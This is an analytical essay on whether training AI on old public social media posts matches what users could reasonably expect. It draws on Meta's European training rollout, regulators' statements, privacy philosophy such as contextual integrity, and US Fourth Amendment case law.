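# Reasonable expectations as a standard for training AI on old posts

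## How old posts came to be used for AI training

Companies train generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, on very large collections of text and pictures. They gather much of this material from the internet, including things ordinary people posted for one another, such as holiday photos, comments on news stories and complaints about trains. They take old posts along with new ones, and many of the old ones date from years before anyone sold a chatbot.

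Whether companies may train AI on old posts often depends on what the person who wrote them could reasonably expect. Judges and regulators apply that standard, in varying forms, in privacy law in Europe and North America, and some copyright arguments resemble it. In the EU it matters most when a company relies on "legitimate interest", the legal ground for using personal data without consent. The company must have a lawful purpose and need the data for it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. The standard is hard to apply because expectations change. Hardly anyone in 2011 could have described generative AI, but by the spring of 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had put a chatbot into both apps across Europe.

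### What training does with a post

Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called parameters, on large amounts of data until the model can produce similar material. Suppose someone captioned a photo "The ferry to Naxos was late again". A program cuts the caption into short pieces and runs them through the model, which computes at each point how probable every possible next piece is. After "The ferry to Naxos was", the model may give "late" a probability of two per cent. The program then shifts the parameters slightly to make "late" a little more probable next time. It repeats this for each piece of each post, across billions of documents. An Associated Press report from June 2024, ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*, says the data helps a model predict the most plausible next word. *AI hot mess*, by the law professor Pesch, notes that Llama,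 Meta's family of models, trains on pictures and videos as well as text.

The ferry caption's effect on the finished model is spread over a great many parameters that also carry the effects of countless other posts, so an engineer cannot cut it out. Deleting the caption from Facebook, or from Meta's training files, does not change those parameters. The only sure remedy is to retrain the model from the start without the caption, and no company will do that for a single request. Researchers have worked on approximations that take less computation, but they cannot yet show that nothing of the post remains. In *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI, told users that training data becomes part of a model irrevocably and that a later objection cannot reverse this. Malta's regulator, IDPC, said in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal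 Data for AI Training* (2025) that this may conflict with the right to erasure, the right in EU law to have one's personal data deleted. A company can still filter a model's output, which hides a post's influence without removing it.

How much this matters for one caption is open to dispute. Meta's privacy policy director, Fratta (2024), wrote in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* that a model is not a database of each person's information, and that training picks up patterns such as colloquial phrases. This is a fair description of the design but an incomplete one, because researchers have got models to reproduce pieces of their training data nearly word for word. Pesch lists cases from GPT-2 in 2021 to Llama 3, GPT-4 and Claude in 2025, some involving personal contact details. Text that appears many times in the data is the most likely to be reproduced.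 A caption that appeared once probably will not be, but nobody can guarantee this.

### Meta and its European users

Meta had trained AI on its users' public posts elsewhere before it planned to do so in Europe. *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe*, Meta's first notice to Europeans about its plans, refers to a September 2023 disclosure that the company used public posts, photos and captions for its AI. Meta informed the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead privacy regulator in the EU, in March 2024 and began sending messages to users in the EU and the UK on 22 May.

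On 10 June 2024 Meta set out the plan in Fratta's post. It would train on posts, comments, photos and captions that adults in Europe had made public, but not on private messages with friends and family. It would rely on legitimate interests instead of asking for consent, and would use people's data unless they opted out through an objection form. Fratta reported that Meta had sent more than two billion notifications and emails in under three weeks. The EU has roughly 450 million inhabitants, so the total is a count of messages and is little evidence of how many people read one. Fratta said the form was three clicks away, but Pesch found the emails cryptic and the form so well hidden that media outlets published step-by-step guides to it.

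Meta's new privacy policy was due to take effect on 26 June 2024, with training to follow soon after. On 6 June the Austrian campaign group noyb announced complaints in eleven countries, partly on the grounds that training is irreversible, as Wolters Kluwer's *Meta's AI Arriving in Europe* records. Meta halted the plan on 14 June. The Data Protection Commission welcomed this as Meta's decision in *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024). Meta, however, said it was disappointed by the regulator's request to halt.

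The pause lasted eleven months. In September 2024 the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, for a formal opinion on AI models, and the Board delivered one in December. On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), the opinion supplied general criteria for regulators to apply, and Meta afterwards reassessed its proposal and changed it. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) therefore overstates the opinion by presenting it as confirmation that the original approach had met the company's legal obligations. The changes gave users a longer notice period, a simpler objection form that worked inside the apps, and information on how to switch all their published posts to private. Meta also took steps to strip identifying details from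 the data and to filter it. The regulator would have had less to ask for if the first version had been as clear and easy as Fratta claimed.

Consumer advocates went to court to stop the training, but judges in Cologne ruled against them on 23 May 2025. Meta began the training on 27 May 2025, about six weeks after the second announcement.

None of these changes limited how old the material could be. Meta had announced that it would use all public information on users' profiles, "including all data from the past", as the HmbBfDI put it. For someone who joined Facebook in 2008 and never restricted a post, that meant seventeen years of posts. Iceland's regulator also pointed this out in Ísland.is' *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans' personal data* (2025), and the IDPC worried that users might not realise that their old posts and images could be used to develop AI.

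The limits of the objection also matter for what follows:

- An objection counts only for future training. Someone who objected in July 2025 kept later posts out of later models, but did not withdraw anything that Meta had used since 27 May.
- It covers the objector's own account. HmbBfDI told people who appear in photos on other accounts to ask the account holder to object or to delete the picture.
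- Meta excluded data from the accounts of EU users under 18. The Hamburg authority described the rule as covering content *posted by* adults. The two wordings give different results for a person who posted at fifteen in 2011 and was 29 when training began.

### Other platforms, and the cases of 2026

LinkedIn planned to train AI on its European members' data from 3 November 2025 and at first wanted to use material going back to 2003, the year the site launched, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) reports that LinkedIn reduced both the kinds of data and the period it would use, but does not give the new starting year. The regulator also stressed that it had neither approved the training nor found it compliant. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, advised members in *LinkedIn and your data* (2025) to object before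 the start date, because the system would not be able to "unlearn" afterwards.

X, formerly Twitter, gave far less warning. According to a legal briefing by Kelly and O'Shea, it turned on data sharing for its chatbot Grok by default for EU users and added an opt-out setting later. Pesch writes that most users learned of this from another user's viral post. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that it opened an inquiry in the second quarter of 2025. *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, lists the inquiry as ongoing.

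Meta provoked two more disputes in 2026, the first over image generation rather than training. On 7 July it launched Muse Image, an image generator inside its chatbot, with a feature that let people generate pictures from public Instagram accounts and was on by default for those accounts. Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July after protests from users and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). AsiaOne's *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026) reports that the photos served as references for new images. A reference photo enters the model as part of someone's request and does not alter the parameters, so Meta could end this use in three days by withdrawing the feature, but it has no comparable way to end its use of posts that it trained on in 2025.

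The second dispute concerned businesses. In October 2026 Meta published new commercial terms that would let it crawl the websites linked to a business account and use their content to develop and train its products. Publishers objected that keeping a Facebook page would mean giving Meta the content of their whole site. *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (Ortutay and Ciobanu, 2026) reports that a Norwegian court suspended the terms on 28 October at the request of 180 media companies, and that the UK's competition authority announced an investigation two days later. A Meta spokesman said the update was meant to retrieve accurate product information for advertising and had nothing to do with scraping news sites. Meta postponed the start from 30 October to 20 November and removed the word "train" from the list of permitted uses. It then put the change on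 hold, according to *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause* (Cole, 2026). *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) calls the delay indefinite.

The pause changed nothing for ordinary users, whose public posts Meta could already use. Users in the US do not have the objection form available in Europe. In *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, the journalist Cole (2026) reports that she saw the option to object in Meta's settings when she set her location to London, but could not find it from the US.

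### Platforms and scrapers

The business terms attracted so much anger partly because they combined two practices that are usually separate, training on a platform's own posts and scraping. When Meta trains on Facebook posts, it uses material that people gave to Meta, on servers that Meta runs. Scraping is the automated copying of web pages by someone other than the site's operator. A company that scrapes a forum, a blog or a photo site has no dealings with the people who wrote there. Meta does both, and has also trained on data it licensed from other firms. Under the October terms, it would have used its position as a platform to obtain permission to scrape.

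People can object more easily when a platform trains on their posts than when a scraper does. A platform knows who wrote a post and when, can message that person, and can tie an objection to an account. A scraper usually has a page of text and perhaps a username. The person will probably never hear from the scraper, and may not know which company to write to. Even where a form exists, objecting takes more work. HmbBfDI noted that Meta's form for people without an account requires more detailed information and supporting documents. The Irish regulator advised users to set old posts to private before a platform starts training, which keeps the posts out of that training but does not affect copies that outsiders made while the posts were public.

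A platform's advantage in giving notice does not settle whether users could reasonably have expected it to train AI on their posts. Because they signed up to the service, users may expect the platform to do more with their posts than a stranger would, or they may expect it to do less because they trusted it with those posts. Whether a platform can change those expectations by rewriting its privacy policy is a separate legal question.

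### Three posts

The example used throughout is three posts by a hypothetical adult in Germany who has had a public Facebook account since 2010 and has never filled in an objection form.

The first example is a holiday photo from 2011 with a caption about a ferry. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than eleven years later, in November 2022.

The second is a comment from January 2023 under a newspaper's post about rail fares. ChatGPT was two months old and much in the news. Meta released its first Llama model the following month and disclosed its training on public posts that September.

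The third post is from August 2024. Meta had begun notifying European users in May, so the person who wrote it had probably received a notice. But Meta had halted the plan in June and had not yet announced a new date, so anyone who followed the story could have thought the matter was closed.

On 27 May 2025, all three posts became available for training on the same terms. Meta's filters may have removed any of them, and nobody outside the company can check whether they did. The person had six weeks' warning and could have objected or made the posts private.

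Fratta stressed that people had chosen to make the content public. On that view, the date of each of the three posts hardly affects whether this person could reasonably expect Meta to train on it. The IDPC disagreed, arguing that people shared the material for social interaction and that using it to train AI is a substantial shift of purpose. That argument does not distinguish the posts by date either, although the person knew quite different things about AI in 2011, in January 2023 and in August 2024, and still more by the time Meta began training.

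## Two meanings of a reasonable expectation

In English, "expectation" can mean a forecast or a claim about what Meta is permitted to do. What the person in Germany knew about AI on each of those dates matters a great deal for the first meaning and much less for the second. People who argue about old posts often switch between the two.

A predictive expectation is a belief about what will probably happen to one's data, and it is reasonable when the evidence supports it. A normative expectation is a claim about what others are entitled to do with one's data, and it is reasonable when there are good grounds for it. Evidence that companies will ignore the claim does not weaken those grounds.

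The philosopher Rima Basu, in *The Ethics of Expectations*, separates the two meanings with the example of a teacher. A teacher can say without contradiction that she expects her students to do the reading but doesn't believe they will, and can plan the lesson accordingly. Nobody can sensibly say the same about tomorrow's rain. A forecaster who turns out to be wrong has made a mistake and should think again, but when students turn up unprepared, the fault is theirs and not the teacher's. Basu adds that the teacher must be expressing more than a wish, because students have no reason to care what she happens to want. Similarly, users who would simply prefer that Meta left their posts alone have not yet given Meta a reason to do so.

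Writers use different labels. Alexander Brown (2017), in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, calls normative expectations "prescriptive". Researchers on social norms use "normative expectations" differently. Rader (2023), in *Data Privacy and Pluralistic Ignorance*, uses the term for people's beliefs about what other people believe. Someone can be quite sure that most users tolerate AI training and still think Meta has no right to do it.

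### How forecasts and claims come apart

People can foresee a use of their data and still resent it. PimEyes, which began in Poland, and Clearview AI, an American start-up, copied pictures of faces from the internet and built services that let customers upload a photo to find other pictures of the same person. Elisa Orrù, in *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data 'up for grabs'?*, reports intense discomfort in the EU and coordinated complaints to several data protection authorities. Once newspapers had covered the story, any reader could predict that a public portrait might end up in such a database, but that gave them no reason to accept it.

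People are glad of some uses they did not expect. Orrù compares two services that looked for signs of suicidal intent in social media posts. Samaritans Radar, from a British charity, let Twitter users choose profiles to monitor and alerted them when a post looked worrying. The charity withdrew it within days because of criticism. Live for Tomorrow, a similar service in New Zealand, was reportedly widely accepted, though the evidence for this is second-hand and thin. It has since become a way of putting people in touch with helplines. Hardly anyone whose posts either service examined could have predicted it, so surprise cannot explain why one was welcome and the other was not.

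The clearest example is burglary. Someone lives on a street with a burglary every month, so they buy a better lock, take out insurance and tell friends they expect to be burgled. When it happens, their forecast was correct, but they have just as much right to complain as before. If forecasts decided what people could complain about, burglars could remove that right by burgling more often. This is the circularity objection familiar from United States search law.

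The burglary example also applies to uses that nobody could have imagined. The resident's claim covers a thief who gets in by copying an electronic key, even if the resident has never heard of such a thing, because the claim is about entering the house by any method. In 2011 the person in Germany had no beliefs about generative AI, but they could still have held a general claim that covered it, for instance that strangers might look at their holiday photo but not turn it into material for a product. "Nobody could have expected this in 2011" is therefore true as a statement about forecasts, but it doesn't settle whether the person had such a claim. A company doesn't settle that either by arguing in its defence that "everybody knows by now that platforms train AI".

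Forecasts can affect claims. When people have organised their lives around a settled practice, breaking it causes them losses, which is one reason the practice ought to continue. A newcomer to a bakery should join the queue partly because everyone else has planned on there being one. The spread of a practice can therefore change what people owe one another over time, and a theory of privacy needs some way to tell when it has.

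### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, who works on information and ethics at Cornell Tech, started from what she called the problem of privacy in public. Existing theories protected intimate and sensitive information but offered little protection for ordinary facts gathered from public places (Nissenbaum 1998). Her answer, contextual integrity, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. In an example from "Privacy" in the textbook *Bit by Bit*, many patients would not mind their doctor sending records to another doctor but would object if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company, even though the records are equally secret in both cases.

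Judging a flow of information starts with identifying its social context, such as health care, education or friendship. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, warns against confusing a context with a place. People's roles, activities and purposes make up a context, so "Facebook" is no more a context than "the building on the corner". Friends sharing holiday photos on Facebook are in one context, and readers arguing about rail fares under a newspaper's post there are in another.

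One then describes the flow by five features: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes. Nissenbaum calls the terms "transmission principles". Consent is the best known, but information may also pass in confidence, by sale, under legal compulsion, or on condition that both sides can see each other. The description needs all five features. A question about whether people mind "sharing photos" leaves out most of them, and the vignette studies built on the theory suggest that people fill in the gaps in different ways.

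The 2011 holiday photo is a good test for people outside Europe too. Tech Policy Press reports that Meta confirmed in September 2024 that it had trained AI on public text and photos going back to 2007. The holiday photo might show the person and a friend on the quay.

| | Sharing the photo in 2011 | Training on it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The person who posted it | Meta, from its stored copy |
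| Recipient | Friends, family and anyone who opened the profile | Meta's AI developers |
| Subject | The person and the friend | The same two people |
| Type of information | Two faces, a holiday, a late ferry | The same picture and caption |
| Terms | The person chooses to post and can delete later | Meta takes it unless the person objects in time, and cannot take it out of the model |

The terms have changed completely, but the subject and the type of information have not, which is why "it was already public" sounds convincing. Nissenbaum makes the same comparison for court records. A paper file that anyone may read at the courthouse and a searchable copy online contain the same words but reach people in very different ways.

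It is harder to say whether the recipient has changed. A scraper is plainly a new recipient, but Meta has had the photo on its servers since 2011. One can argue that Meta as host of a profile and Meta as builder of AI models are different recipients, because Nissenbaum defines recipients by the capacity in which they act. That is defensible but a little strained, since any company that thinks of a new use would become a new recipient. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged her to add a sixth feature, how the recipient uses the information. In 2019 she wrote that she was increasingly persuaded, mainly because one company can get another's data by buying that company. Training by a platform on its own users' posts is an even better reason to add the feature, because it changes the use far more obviously than it changes the flow.

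### How the theory judges something new

A flow that departs from the established norms of its context violates contextual integrity at first sight, as training on the holiday photo does in the table above. Nissenbaum does not treat this as a final judgment, because rejecting every departure would mean rejecting many good inventions and would leave no way to criticise bad old habits. She starts by presuming that established norms are right, then compares them with the new practice on three levels: the interests of everyone affected, ethical and political values such as freedom and fairness, and the purposes of the context.

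On interests, Meta has a respectable case. One ferry caption is worth almost nothing to it, but a very large number of captions help a model handle the way people write, which benefits the chatbot's users. The interests on the other side are the small risk that the model will reproduce something personal, the effort of objecting, and the loss of any real chance to take the photo back. On values, it is awkward for Meta that it alone set the terms and counted silence as agreement.

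The purposes of the context are the most distinctive part of the test. In Nissenbaum's example, patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to doctors or stay away, so a leak harms health care as well as the patient. People share holiday photos to keep up with friends. If they respond to AI training by closing their profiles and posting less, this practice suffers, and the chatbot does little to support it. A company could reply that few people have changed their habits, which may or may not be true.

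Someone who objects that it is their photo and their decision is claiming a right to control their information, but Nissenbaum rejects control as the only test of privacy. She holds that public health officials may sometimes receive a patient's information against the patient's wishes, because that serves the purposes of medicine.

Her critics say that so many open questions make the theory easy to manipulate. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Diamantis describes how a judge would apply it to a new technology. The judge looks for an older setting that resembles the new one, as scholars once compared search engines with public libraries, and treats the new flow of information as suspect if it breaks the older setting's norms. The company can then try to show that the flow serves good ends. For AI training, the outcome depends mostly on which older setting the judge chooses. Meta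 would compare the model to someone who learns to write by reading other people's letters, while the user would compare Meta to a landlord who copies the tenants' letters for a business of his own. Diamantis predicts that companies will win most such contests because they have more money and more practice in court. This is a serious worry about using the theory as a legal rule, but less of a worry about using it to find out what people disagree about.

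Nissenbaum favours established norms because she presumes that they reflect a settled compromise between many interests, though she admits that some may instead reflect the wishes of the powerful. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) argues that once posting photos is normal, contextual integrity cannot detect new harms that follow from it, such as fake pornography made from old videos. That goes too far, since one can accept the posting as normal and still find that the later flow of information breaks norms. The objection will have more force if training itself becomes normal, because the presumption in favour of established norms will then favour the companies.

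### The argument from the understanding at posting

Many people who object to training on old posts have a simpler argument in mind, which has three premises:

1. The person shared the post on an understanding about who would see it and what for.
2. Anyone who uses the post later must stay within that understanding or get new permission.
3. Training an AI model goes beyond the understanding.

If all three are true, nobody may train on the post without asking. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) presents a version of this argument in which an imagined assembly of users and non-users decides whether companies may train image generators on old uploads. The assembly refuses, largely because people who agreed to share their pictures did not know that such technology could arise.

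People post with an audience in mind. In *Privacy in Public?* (2023), Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya describe how a joke meant for three followers can reach strangers years later, without the context that made it a joke. They also note that Twitter users switch their accounts between public and protected to control who sees their posts. But a poster's expectation can bind others only if a reader would recognise it. Readers would recognise, for example, that a holiday photo on a personal profile is there for people to look at and talk about. That understanding is real but vague, and by 2011 it existed alongside the public knowledge that Facebook made its money from advertising.

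Requiring later users to stay within the original understanding or ask again conflicts with practices that most people accept. If a historian of island tourism cites the ferry caption in 2040, a use the person never pictured or permitted, then on a strict reading the historian does wrong, as does anyone who publishes a dead soldier's letters. A defender can reply that the historian reads the caption as a traveller's remark about a ferry and follows professional rules about naming people. But Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya point out that changing a name does little for someone quoted exactly, because anyone can search for the words. They also cite evidence that users are generally uncomfortable with research they have not heard about. The historian's best defence is the public value of the work and the care that goes into it, and neither depends on what the person understood in 2011.

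Web archives sharpen the conflict because they keep pages their owners have deleted. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya rechecked two samples of tweets they had collected about the 2020 US election and found only 54 per cent still accessible. Users had deleted about 22 per cent, and a further 4 per cent came from accounts that users had made private or deactivated. Most of the other missing tweets came from suspended accounts. Tweets on less contentious subjects probably survive more often. The researchers treat a deletion as an implied opt-out but acknowledge that an accurate record of public speech is a public good. An archive can partly meet the objection by removing pages on request, but then its justification is again the value of the record.

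Search engines seem easier to justify. They lead readers to the page, which is usually what the publisher wants, and they can drop it after the owner deletes it. People who put up pages before web search engines existed could not have had them in mind, but it would be odd to say that the first search engines wronged them all. However, PimEyes, which uses a picture of someone's face to find other photos of them online, is also a search engine, so the judgment has to depend on what a search does to the people it finds.

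Machine translation is the hardest case for anyone who objects only to chatbots. Translating the ferry caption for a cousin in Athens serves the purpose for which the person posted it. Developers, however, train translation systems on large amounts of other people's text, and Orrù lists automatic translation among the applications of the same language models that run chatbots. Few people mind having helped a program learn Greek. Someone who objects only to chatbots can answer that a translator does not imitate the people whose sentences it learned from, but this answer weakens when the same model translates and runs a chatbot. The consistent position is that training a translator also goes beyond what people understood when they posted, but does more good or less harm.

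In *The Great Scrape*, a 2025 article, the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog similarly argue that scraping conflicts with the basic principles of privacy law, but that a complete ban would be a mistake because search, research and journalism depend on scraping. They want the law to consider the public interest instead. Stephen Downes, in a post also called *The Great Scrape*, objects that their definition makes a web browser a scraper, and asks whether he must now notify people whose posts he reads. He is right that the use of a tool proves nothing, but he does not show that reading one blog has the same effects as copying millions.

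These cases call for an exception to the premise, so that later users must stay within the understanding, get new permission, or have a good enough justification for doing neither. This is close to Nissenbaum's benefit of the doubt. The exception allows the historian's use, but it also means the argument no longer forbids AI training outright. Opponents now have to show that training has a weaker justification than the uses they accept. Their best point is that training is irreversible, whereas an archive can delete a page and a search engine can drop a link. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) lists reversibility, specificity and foreseeability among the assumptions behind traditional consent that generative AI upsets.

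Asking for new permission also has practical problems. Orrù raises two in response to a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Ploug, who would let people refuse AI profiling based on their public data unless they consent. One person's consent may reveal things about their relatives, and people can't refuse a scraper they have never heard of, although a platform can at least ask its own users.

The remaining claim, that training goes beyond the understanding, depends largely on how training is described. In 2011, few people would have been surprised to hear that Facebook uses posts to improve its products, but nearly everyone would have been surprised to hear the same practice described as using posts to build a machine that writes and draws. The more specific description is fairer, because "improve its products" could cover almost anything and would leave the understanding without limits. The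 answer is less clear for later posts. *From Clicks to Consensus* allows that an assembly considering images from a time when users knew about generative AI might move on to discussing which sites and kinds of image to permit.

### When an expectation deserves protection

People have many expectations of one another that nobody is obliged to meet. Philosophers often call an expectation "legitimate" if it has a proper claim to respect, and they have disagreed about what gives it that claim.

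John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), based legitimate expectations on just institutions. In a passage Brown quotes, he wrote that people who take part in just arrangements "acquire claims on one another defined by publicly recognized rules", and that someone who has done their share has a right to the treatment the rules provide for. Allen Buchanan took this to imply that nobody can have legitimate expectations under unjust rules. Brown is not convinced, because Rawls was describing an ideal society and did not say what follows in a flawed one. Either way, Rawls's idea supports a user's expectation that companies will obey fair, published rules, which in the EU include data protection law. But data protection law itself refers to what people can reasonably expect, so using it to find out which expectations are legitimate is circular.

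T. M. Scanlon's account of promises holds that someone who knowingly leads you to rely on them ought, for that reason, not to let you down. If Facebook had assured the person in 2011 that it would never train AI on the photo, then on Scanlon's account the training would wrong that person in particular. But Facebook could hardly have given that assurance when nobody was discussing such training.

Brown offers a broader account, designed for government agencies. He holds that a citizen's expectation is legitimate if the agency had taken on the job of deciding matters that affect the citizen's important interests and was responsible for the citizen's belief about what it would do. An agency may be responsible for that belief because it gave an assurance, or because it negligently let people go on relying on a practice it knew would change. If it has only let a practice continue, without negligence,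 people can expect a fair procedure before it changes the practice, but not that the practice will last.

Brown's example of negligence comes from Trafford, in the north of England. A woman who received council money for a man's care asked whether she could employ her son, although council policy normally ruled out employing relatives who lived in the same household. She got no clear answer and hired him. The council knew by mid-2012 but did nothing for a year, then gave her four weeks' notice that the money would stop. The ombudsman found that the council's failure to warn her had created a legitimate expectation. Investors in Greek government bonds fared worse against the European Central Bank in 2015. They had counted on the Bank to keep accepting the bonds as collateral, but it had made only general statements and had said plainly that it did not control the conditions they were relying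 on.

Meta somewhat resembles the council, because it alone decides what happens to many years of posts and users cannot negotiate. X would do worse than Meta on Brown's test of negligence, because it gave its users far less warning. But Brown says that we cannot ordinarily blame businesses for failing to warn us that they may change their behaviour. He allows for possible exceptions among private organisations with responsibilities like those of an agency. A social network that holds much of someone's personal history fits that description better than a shop does, but the comparison stretches an account that he built for public administration.

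Neither Scanlon's account nor Brown's supports a complaint against a scraper that has never dealt with the person, because it has neither assured them of anything nor caused them to believe anything. Scrapers show users the least consideration and, on these accounts, owe them the least. Anyone who finds this perverse has to base the complaint on a general social practice, like the bakery queue, that binds newcomers who promised nothing. But by 2011 search engines and archives had been copying public pages for well over a decade, so there was no practice of leaving public posts alone. At most, one can claim a narrower practice about what people did with the copies.

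### Publishing to the world

The opposing view is at its strongest here. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya, who reject it, describe it as the idea that social media is a conscious effort to speak to the world, by people who make their own decisions on platforms they have agreed to use. Its defenders can add that nobody who publishes anything can list its uses in advance. A pamphleteer does not know who will read, quote or mock the pamphlet, and that openness is much of what makes publishing worth doing. On their view, if later uses had to be listed when something was posted, every poster could veto any new use of their posts, by historians and translators as well as chatbot developers. The person in Germany could also have shown the photo only to friends, but chose the wider audience and whatever came with it.

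Those considerations show that a use is not wrong merely because the person could not foresee it, but they do not show that the person accepted every use. Someone who goes to a large party cannot foresee everything that will happen there, and accepts spilled wine and dull conversation but not theft. Similarly, a person can publish a portrait, expect strangers to see it, and still have a sound complaint against a company that adds it to a face database. Anyone who thinks that public posts are open to all uses must also defend Clearview AI's face database, which most people who find the view attractive would not want to do.

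People who posted publicly also chose their audience with less information than it might seem. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya observe that being in public online feels anonymous and gives people far less control than being in public on a street, where they can see who is listening and most remarks are forgotten. Their point is stronger for a chatty comment than for a campaigner's manifesto, so the view that publishing means acceptance is more persuasive for the manifesto.

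The view also does not apply to people who published nothing. The friend on the quay in 2011 did not open the account, choose the setting or write the caption, and may never have seen the photo online. The friend therefore did not accept whatever the account holder accepted by posting it.

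## How United States search law deals with new technology

American judges have used an expectations test since 1967, applying it to wiretaps, aircraft, heat sensors and mobile phones. The test comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. Police generally need a warrant to search, and a judge may grant one only if there is good reason to think the search will turn up evidence. If a police action does not count as a search, the amendment requires neither a warrant nor a reason for it, so much of the case law is about what counts as a search.

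### Harlan's two-part test

Courts at first looked for physical intrusion. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that agents who tapped a suspect's phone lines had not searched anything, because they never entered his property. The Court changed course in *Katz v. United States* (1967), where federal agents had recorded a man's calls with a listening device attached to the outside of a public phone booth. It held that this was a search even though the device did not go through the wall.

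Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed with the result and wrote a short opinion of his own, which later courts adopted as the test. He set two requirements:

1. The person has shown an actual expectation of privacy. Lawyers call this the subjective part.
2. Society is prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable.

The man in the booth met the subjective requirement by shutting the door. He met the objective one because people generally accept that a caller in a closed booth is speaking in private. Harlan contrasted this with a conversation in the open, where the speaker may hope that nobody is listening but cannot reasonably expect it. Public Facebook posts are like the open conversation, so an officer who reads the ferry caption on a public profile has not conducted a search.

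Harlan's wording leaves open whether an "expectation" is a prediction about how much privacy people will have or a claim about how much they should have. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court's newest decision on the test, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that after almost sixty years nobody knows which it is. Harlan himself had become uneasy with the test much earlier. In his dissent in *United States v. White* (1971), a case about an informant who secretly transmitted his conversations to the police, he wrote that judges should not simply recite the risks people have come to expect without considering whether imposing them is desirable.

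### From dialled numbers to location records

In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police had the phone company record the numbers a robbery suspect dialled from home. The Court found no search, because he had given the numbers to the company voluntarily and so took the risk that it would pass them on. Lawyers call this reasoning the third-party doctrine.

In a footnote, the justices considered how Harlan's test could go wrong. If the government announced on national television that officers would now enter any home without a warrant, people might stop expecting privacy at home. A refugee from a totalitarian country might wrongly assume that American police listen to every call. In such cases, the Court said, what the person actually believes should play no part, and judges should make a "normative inquiry" into what people are entitled to expect. The footnote gives judges no method for noticing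 a change in expectations that takes twenty years.

*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) raised the problem of gradual change. Agents had used a thermal imager, a camera that shows heat, to scan a house in Oregon from across the street. Part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that police carry out a search when they use a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that they could once have learned only by going inside. He had a precedent for considering how common a technology is. In 1986 the Court had allowed police to look into a fenced yard from a plane without a warrant, partly because private and commercial flights were routine.

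In Kyllo v. United States (2001), Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion protected the home from government searches using sense-enhancing technology, on the condition that the technology was "not in general public use". Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in his dissent that the threat to privacy will grow as intrusive equipment becomes easier to buy, yet under Scalia's wording the protection may shrink. Anyone can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone. Scalia also said the aim was to preserve the degree of privacy against the government that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted in 1791. That aim doesn't depend on how common a device is, so it conflicts with the condition once a device is widely sold.

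Police who arrest someone may search the person's pockets and bag without a warrant, and lower courts had often applied this rule to phones. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously declined to do so. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that equating a phone with a briefcase was like equating a flight to the moon with a ride on horseback because both get people from one place to another. He reasoned that a phone holds so much more than a bag that police must generally get a warrant to search it.

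*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned the records a phone company creates whenever a phone connects to a mast. Police investigating store robberies had obtained a suspect's records without a warrant, which showed his approximate location an average of about 101 times a day. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days or more of such records is a search. It later explained in *Chatrie* that police in earlier times could follow a car for weeks only at great expense and seldom did, so people expected that nobody was keeping a complete record of their movements. That expectation began as a prediction based on cost. By 2018 the prediction was no longer reliable, but the Court protected the expectation anyway. It also refused to apply the third-party doctrine, because people carry phones everywhere and can hardly avoid creating the records.

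*Chatrie* arose from the robbery of a credit union in Virginia. Police obtained a warrant that required Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building. The data came from Location History, an opt-in service that records a phone's position about every two minutes. The government argued that opting in was a free choice, since only about a third of account holders had done so, and conceded that the case would be much closer if the figure were 80 per cent. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected counting users in this way. She asked whether people would lose protection if a popular feature became less popular, and what would happen if only one age group used it. Neither users nor police could know the answer in advance, when they need it. The Court held that the police had carried out a search but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was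 good enough.

### The circularity objection

Many judges and scholars think Harlan's test undermines itself. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Protection follows expectations. The Fourth Amendment applies only where people can reasonably expect privacy.
2. Expectations follow practice. People learn what to expect from what the government does and what courts allow.
3. Therefore practice can remove protection. A government that watches people openly for long enough will lower their expectations, and can then point to those low expectations in court.

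Justices Scalia, Kennedy, Stevens and Alito have all voiced, in some form, the worry that the test is circular. The law professors Kugler and Strahilevitz show in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017) that this worry covers two problems. The first is that if "reasonable" just means "what earlier decisions allowed", courts applying the test are relying on their own past rulings. The Supreme Court answered this in 1978 by saying that expectations must have a source outside search law, such as property law or understandings that society shares. The second is that if people adjust their understandings to whatever courts and police do, those shared understandings also depend on court decisions, and the test is still circular.

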